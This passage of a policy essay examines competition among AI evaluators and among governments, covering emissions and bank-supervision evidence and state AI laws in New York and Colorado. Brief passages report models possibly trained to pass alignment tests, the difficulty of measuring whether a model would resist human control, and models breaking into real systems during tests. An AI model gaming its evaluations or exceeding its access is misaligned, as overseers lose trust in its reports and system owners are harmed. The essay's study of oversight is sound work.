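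The case for competition rests on speed and skill. Private verifiers can pay salaries closer to those at AI companies, and a verifier that finds a cheaper or more accurate test can win customers. Several organisations trying different methods may also discover more than a single official laboratory would.

Leniency can win customers too. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities that were all supposed to apply the same legal limits. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. This is a correlation, but it closely matches what you would expect if drivers looked for an easy test.

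In Lerner and Tirole's certifier model, this behaviour is limited because users stop trusting a certifier that approves too much. A legal defence weakens that limit. If every licensed verifier's certificate protects a developer equally well in court, the developer has little reason to pay for a demanding one. The government would itself then have to identify lenient verifiers.

It is hard to identify a lenient verifier by watching outcomes, because the worst AI accidents should be rare. Suppose the models approved by one verifier each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and those approved by a more lenient verifier have a 0.2% chance. Over fifty model-years, the first verifier would have a clean record about 95% of the time and the second about 90%. A regulator could not tell from these records which verifier allowed twice the risk. It would have to repeat some of the verifiers'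 tests and compare the results.

### Remedies when evaluators are scarce

The Gujarat reforms offer a starting point, but they relied on a supply of licensed auditors who could all take the same kind of measurement. Qualified AI evaluators are few, and a specialist in biological weapons cannot replace one in cybersecurity. METR's team at Anthropic has six people. Similar teams at seven leading developers would need about forty people in total, many of whom would have to come from the developers. Strict rules against evaluators having worked for a developer would make the shortage worse, at least at first.

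Randomly assigning a new evaluator to every model would work poorly. With only two or three qualified teams, each would expect to meet the same developer again and might still avoid offending it. New teams would also need time to learn the company's systems. A public body could instead assign evaluators for several years, choosing at random among those with the right skills. The developer could object to an evaluator for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest or a security problem, but could not propose a replacement.

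**Pooled fees** need no extra evaluators, so governments could introduce them sooner. Developers would pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and a body outside their control would pay for the work. But if the fees were fixed and developers still chose whom to hire, evaluators could not compete on price and would have more reason to attract clients by being lenient. Pooled fees therefore work best when someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator. They would also do little for an evaluator like METR, which depends on developers for access, unless the law gave it a right to see the model and the relevant records.

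**Repeat tests** make better use of scarce experts than two full evaluations. A second team could check a random sample of results, as the technical staff did in Gujarat, without the first team knowing which ones. The developer would have to preserve the exact version of the model, and the evaluator would have to keep its prompts, settings and transcripts. Some repeats would be cheap for a company with revenue above $500 million. ARC Prize's best runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $19,000 with the adapter and $26,000 with the standard harness. An uplift study with human volunteers would cost much more to repeat.

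The second team should also change the harness or the prompts in some tests, because repeating a weak test exactly will produce the same reassuring result.

Repeat tests are also less useful for misalignment, because researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model would resist human control. A second sample from a chimney can show that an auditor's first reading was false because everyone agrees on how to measure smoke. With misalignment, two honest teams could disagree about the same transcripts. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is therefore too early to speak of "auditing", and that developers may have trained their models to do well on the alignment tests they report. For this kind of risk, publishing the evidence and reasoning would be more useful than a certificate, since other researchers could then dispute the judgement.

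**Accreditation** means that an outside body checks an evaluator's competence and procedures before the evaluator may work. In 2025, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for organisations that audit AI management systems. Such rules can exclude unskilled evaluators, but Gujarat's auditors were already licensed when they reported false readings. A licence for AI evaluators would do more good if the licensing body repeated some of their tests and could suspend them for inaccurate results. The licence should also cover security. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real systems during tests that an outside partner had mistakenly connected to the internet.

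Developers have good reason to be careful about access, because a leaked model or training method could help rivals and criminals. Evaluators can work on the developer's premises and computers, as METR does at Anthropic, so that the model stays there. A public body could vet evaluators once for all developers, which would stop a company from using a slow security check to keep out a strict evaluator. The evaluator could then send its full findings to the regulator and publish a redacted version. Anthropic's redactions in November would have been less troubling if a public official had seen the missing evidence and had the power to act on it.

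## Whether competition between regulators lowers requirements

Choosing a jurisdiction is a bigger step than choosing a standards body. A developer can usually ignore a standard it dislikes, but it must obey the law wherever it operates and can escape it only by moving its offices and staff or stopping sales there. The two choices can still affect each other. Under a loose equivalence clause, a developer can satisfy one government with a certificate from a lenient standards body, and other governments that fear losing the developer may then accept the same certificate.

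The fear that governments will compete by relaxing their rules is much older than AI. In 1933, US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that American states competing to register companies had run a race "not of diligence but of laxity". Such a contest is now called a race to the bottom.

### A game between two governments

Suppose two countries, North and South, each host one AI developer, which brings its host 6 units of taxes and jobs. Each government sets strict or lax rules for the developers based there. The developers sell worldwide and can move between the countries at no cost. A developer under strict rules does no harm, while one under lax rules causes 2 units of harm in each country. These numbers are invented.

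If both governments are strict, each gets 6. If North relaxes its rules, both developers move there. North gains 12, suffers harm of 4 and ends up with 8. South loses its developer, suffers the same harm and ends up with −4. South can raise its total to 2 by relaxing its rules too, which leaves both governments with 2 instead of 6.

The result changes if each country's rules cover every product sold there, wherever the maker is based. Moving no longer helps a developer, so each government keeps its 6 units of taxes and jobs. Suppose each developer's product, if sold under lax rules, causes 1 unit of harm where it is sold and 1 in the other country.

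| Rules | Payoffs when rules cover firms based in the country | Payoffs when rules cover products sold in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | North 6, South 6 | North 6, South 6 |
| North lax, South strict | North 8, South −4 | North 4, South 4 |
| Both lax | North 2, South 2 | North 2, South 2 |

When rules apply to sales, each government does better by being strict, whatever the other does. But governments can still set their rules too low, because some of the harm falls abroad. Suppose strict rules would impose a burden of 3 on a country, through higher prices and delays, and prevent harm of 2 at home and 2 abroad. Its government will stay lax because the burden exceeds the harm prevented at home, even though it is less than the total harm prevented. A shared minimum can help in this situation even when no company threatens to move.

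A developer can also threaten not to sell in a country with strict requirements. The threat is believable only if complying would cost more than the developer earns there, so it is more effective against a small market than a large one.

Most AI laws that matter to frontier developers apply based on where a model is sold. The EU AI Act covers models sold in the EU by companies based anywhere. New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In 2024 Jason Kwon of OpenAI warned that California's SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied that it covered companies doing business in California wherever they were headquartered. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, but the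 main reason he gave was that it regulated models by size rather than by the risk of their use.

### The California and Brussels effects

Large markets can also raise requirements. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. US law lets California set stricter limits on car emissions than the national ones, and lets other states adopt them. Carmakers that already build cleaner cars for California have less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere, and may want their rivals to face them. The effect requires the strict jurisdiction to have a market too valuable for companies to give up.

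Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, made a similar argument about the EU in 2012. She called it the Brussels effect and set out five conditions for it. The market must be large, officials must be able to enforce the rules, and the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere and apply to something that cannot easily move, such as consumers. Companies must also find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate version for other markets.

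Critics often focus on the last condition, because companies can separate markets more easily than the theory suggests. Apple adopted the USB-C charging port for iPhones worldwide in 2023, before an EU rule required it, since making two kinds of phone would have been wasteful. When another EU law required Apple to allow rival app stores, Apple at first allowed them only in the EU, because software can check where a user lives. Critics also point out that governments may copy EU laws for their own reasons and may lack the staff to enforce them.

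AI models resemble both the port and the app stores. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer will usually sell one model everywhere. If EU rules lead it to test that model more thoroughly before release, users elsewhere benefit too. When California requires a company to publish a safety framework, people in every country can read it. But a developer can easily vary features, safeguards and access by country, so rules about those may have little effect abroad.

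### Evidence from banks and ships

Banking offers a rare chance to compare two regulators applying the same rules to the same firms. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered US banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Each examination rates the bank's soundness from 1, the best, to 5. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to study ratings from 1996 to 2010 at banks with assets below $10 billion. The law sets the timetable, so a bank in trouble cannot choose the easier supervisor for its next examination.

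Federal supervisors lowered ratings about twice as often as state supervisors, and state supervisors reversed some of those downgrades at their next visit. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal supervision. An earlier version of the study by Agarwal and colleagues found more bank failures in states with more lenient supervisors. State regulators complained that two of the four economists worked for Federal Reserve banks, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. That is a fair reason to check the analysis, but the economists' employers could not affect how many banks failed.

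In the earlier version, Agarwal and colleagues suggested that industry influence could explain part of the difference. In the later one, they attributed the difference to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for the idea that supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks.

Concern for local business also drives the race to the bottom in the game. But the banks in this study did not choose who examined them, so the study is not evidence that competition made supervisors lenient. It does show that two governments can have identical rules and still enforce very different requirements.

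Banks can also change their main supervisor by changing their charter or membership. Marcelo Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, found in a 2014 paper that supervisors gave better ratings to incoming banks than to similar banks they already oversaw, and that the incoming banks later failed more often than others with the same rating. This is closer to direct evidence that regulators lower their requirements to attract firms.

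Shipowners have even more freedom, because they can register a ship in a country where they have no other business. Low taxes and less demanding rules have attracted owners to registries in countries such as Panama and Liberia. In her 2006 book *Flagging Standards*, the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre described the result as a race to the middle. Ships still have to enter foreign ports, where officials can inspect and detain them, and officials inspect ships from registries with bad records more often. The ports' rules work like the rules on sales in the game, because an owner cannot avoid them by changing flags.

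### New York's move towards California

New York replaced much of its frontier AI law before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's comparison, the amendments removed several of the toughest requirements, but made others stricter and added new ones.

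| Requirement | Original RAISE Act | Amended RAISE Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Annual independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Specific protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for a later violation | $30 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| Deaths or serious injuries that define the gravest harm | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
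| Deadline for reporting an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Public report on each new model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ownership disclosure and a fee for the regulator | No | Yes | No |

Overall, New York's law became weaker. The new reports give the public more information, but the original law would have kept some models off the market and required outsiders to check developers' compliance. New York's Department of Financial Services can now write further rules, which could raise the requirements again.

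The threat of developers leaving does not explain the change well because the law would have covered any large developer whose model operated in New York. Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). Legislators then persuaded her to keep some of their provisions.

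Lobbying probably contributed, partly through its effect on California's SB 53. City & State New York (2025) reported that Hochul's opening offer copied SB 53 almost word for word, and that California had changed SB 53 significantly at the request of AI developers. If so, the developers' lobbying in California gave Hochul a weaker text to copy. Hochul also signed the law eight days after President Trump ordered a campaign against state AI laws, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge it. A law that closely matched California's would at least weaken the complaint that states were imposing conflicting rules.

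This was a California effect in which the larger state's law led New York to weaken its stricter one. But it did not start a general race to the bottom. Illinois required independent audits in July 2026, less than four months after New York dropped them.

### Colorado and the threat to leave

Colorado is the clearest case of companies threatening to leave a state over an AI law. Its 2024 law required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions such as hiring and health care. More than 300 business leaders complained that regulation was damaging the state's economy, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The data company Palantir, which had named the AI law in its financial filings as a possible burden, moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in early 2026. The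 head of Boom Supersonic, an aircraft maker, said that Texas and North Carolina wanted his company and that it might move.

On 14 May 2026 Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement for the state's AI law, which takes effect in January 2027. It removed the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026)) and the required impact assessments and risk-management programmes (Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*). People can still correct wrong information about themselves and, in some cases, ask a human to review a decision.

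The threats may have worked even though moving a headquarters would have brought limited relief. The 2024 law covered companies doing business in Colorado, so Palantir would still have had duties for any covered product it sold there. A company that moved its staff out of Colorado could avoid the rules on hiring and managing people there, but it could escape the law completely only by giving up its Colorado business. Some in the industry predicted that technology companies would leave the Colorado market (Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*), which is more believable for a state of about six million people than for the EU.

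Polis's office said the new law would "keep Colorado a top state for innovation and entrepreneurship" (MLex, *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law*, 2026), which suggests he was thinking about where companies would go. But he told the Journal that far more companies were arriving than leaving, and Brianna Titone, who co-sponsored the 2024 law, called the threats "a scare tactic". A business group counted 98 companies that had left Colorado or decided against coming, but its count starts in 2019, so it is poor evidence about the AI law.

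Polis wanted changes from the start and invited revisions when he signed the 2024 law. LexBlog attributes the rewrite mainly to business pressure and a working group he appointed. Federal pressure came later. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado law, and a judge suspended enforcement while the legislature worked on the replacement. Lobbying and the governor's own views are therefore the best-supported explanation. Lobbyists also argued that companies might leave, but nobody has shown that this risk decided the outcome.

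### Attempts to override state laws

Companies that dislike several states' laws can also ask the federal government to override them all, which is called pre-emption. They then need to persuade only one legislature and do not have to move. Whether this lowers requirements depends on the federal rules that replace the state ones.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year block on state AI laws. LawAI, a legal research organisation, notes that their proposal would have replaced AI-specific state laws with "essentially nothing". The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1, and another attempt that November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) also failed.

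On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The Commerce Department was due to list those laws by 11 March 2026 but had not done so when the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit over Colorado's AI Act in April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The White House also put direct pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah (MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*). In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a draft statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's.

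None of these steps is an act of Congress. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the Commission has the power to remove state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). No court settled the question in the Colorado case because the state replaced its law first. State AI laws therefore remained in force at the start of December 2026, although the pressure may already have made some states more cautious.

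The main bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026 with four colleagues. It would require frontier developers to publish risk frameworks, report incidents and undergo independent audits. Licensed private organisations would continuously assess the largest developers, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe (BillTrack50). In return, states could not impose new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The sponsors presented one national standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

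This bill would raise requirements for a developer in California, because it requires audits and SB 53 does not. The disadvantage would come later, if the federal rules became outdated and states could not add to them. An earlier draft limited pre-emption to three years, which would have reduced that risk (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). More than 200 state legislators, almost equally divided between the parties, still asked Congress to remove pre-emption from that draft (Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026)).

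Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Democrats take control of the House in January, when sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed.

### Models withheld from Europe

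Developers have withheld products from the EU more often than they have moved out of a state. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model (one that handles images and sound as well as text) in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). Fortune (2025) listed delays to OpenAI's Sora video tool and to products from Google, Microsoft and Apple.

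*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, provides the most systematic count of delayed and withheld releases. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Developers released 11% of them later in the EU than in the United States, or not at all, and the figure for Britain was 7%. The paper identifies 68 such cases and tentatively names regulation as the main cause of 56. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain.

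Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially for training on personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. But its duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months covered by their data, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, and GovAI attributes the difference between 11% and 7% to stricter enforcement in the EU and to slower explanations of how the law applies to AI. As with the banks, the regulators' conduct mattered as well as the text of the law. A regulator could therefore shorten some delays by publishing clear guidance sooner, without lowering any requirement.

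Delays became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. GovAI suggests that companies had become better at compliance and that regulators had clarified the rules. There is no sign that the EU dropped a safety requirement to bring a particular model back. The EU did postpone its high-risk rules, which it said was mainly because standards and guidance were late, but the postponement did not cover frontier models.

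US national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than EU law. In June 2026 US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos, its more capable model for finding software flaws. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) described governments worldwide scrambling for AI they could control themselves. Before the controls, Anthropic had already declined one invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament, at short notice. The Commission responded to the limited access by promising to use its powers rather than offering easier rules. A spokesman said that once enforcement powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access" (IAPP).

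### Minimum rules and experiments

A shared minimum stops governments from attracting developers by going below an agreed level but lets them require more, while a ceiling stops them from doing either. Trahan's November outline is a minimum, and the July bill is closer to a ceiling in the three areas it covers. With a minimum, officials would have to compare state laws one requirement at a time to decide which are more protective. New York's law, for example, has a shorter deadline than California's for most incident reports but no specific protection for whistleblowers, so neither is stricter in every respect.

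The case for letting states differ is that nobody yet knows which AI rules work, and Congress can learn from what states try. Tech Policy Press reports that the frontier-developer provisions in the federal draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act appear to draw on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. If a federal ceiling on state requirements had been in force since 2024, Congress would have had fewer examples.

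States are better at testing whether a rule is practical than whether it makes people safer. When Illinois begins its audits in 2028, other states will learn how much the audits cost, how many qualified auditors exist and what kinds of problem the audits find. But the same few developers sell the same models everywhere, so an audit for Illinois may also protect people in California. Comparing accidents in the two states would then be a poor way to measure what the audits achieved. Because other states benefit from Illinois's audits, they also have a reason to wait and let Illinois face the political opposition.

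Mutual recognition, in which governments accept one another's approvals, would save developers from repeating tests. The EU has long used this approach for goods. In 1979 its highest court ruled that Germany could not keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur just because it contained less alcohol than German law required. A product lawfully sold in one member state can generally be sold in the others, unless there is a strong reason to block it, such as protecting health.

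If governments recognized each other's AI approvals unconditionally, a developer could seek approval from the most lenient government and then sell everywhere. Governments would again have a reason to attract developers with easy rules. Recognition should therefore require each government to meet the shared minimum and to give the others its full test results.

State and federal bank supervisors applied the same rules and still reached different ratings, so agreeing on written rules would not be enough. Each government should also be able to repeat a random sample of the others' tests, as technical staff did with the auditors' readings in Gujarat, and to suspend recognition of another government's tests if their results are consistently too favourable. Governments could use different methods as long as each met the shared minimum, so they might still discover better tests.
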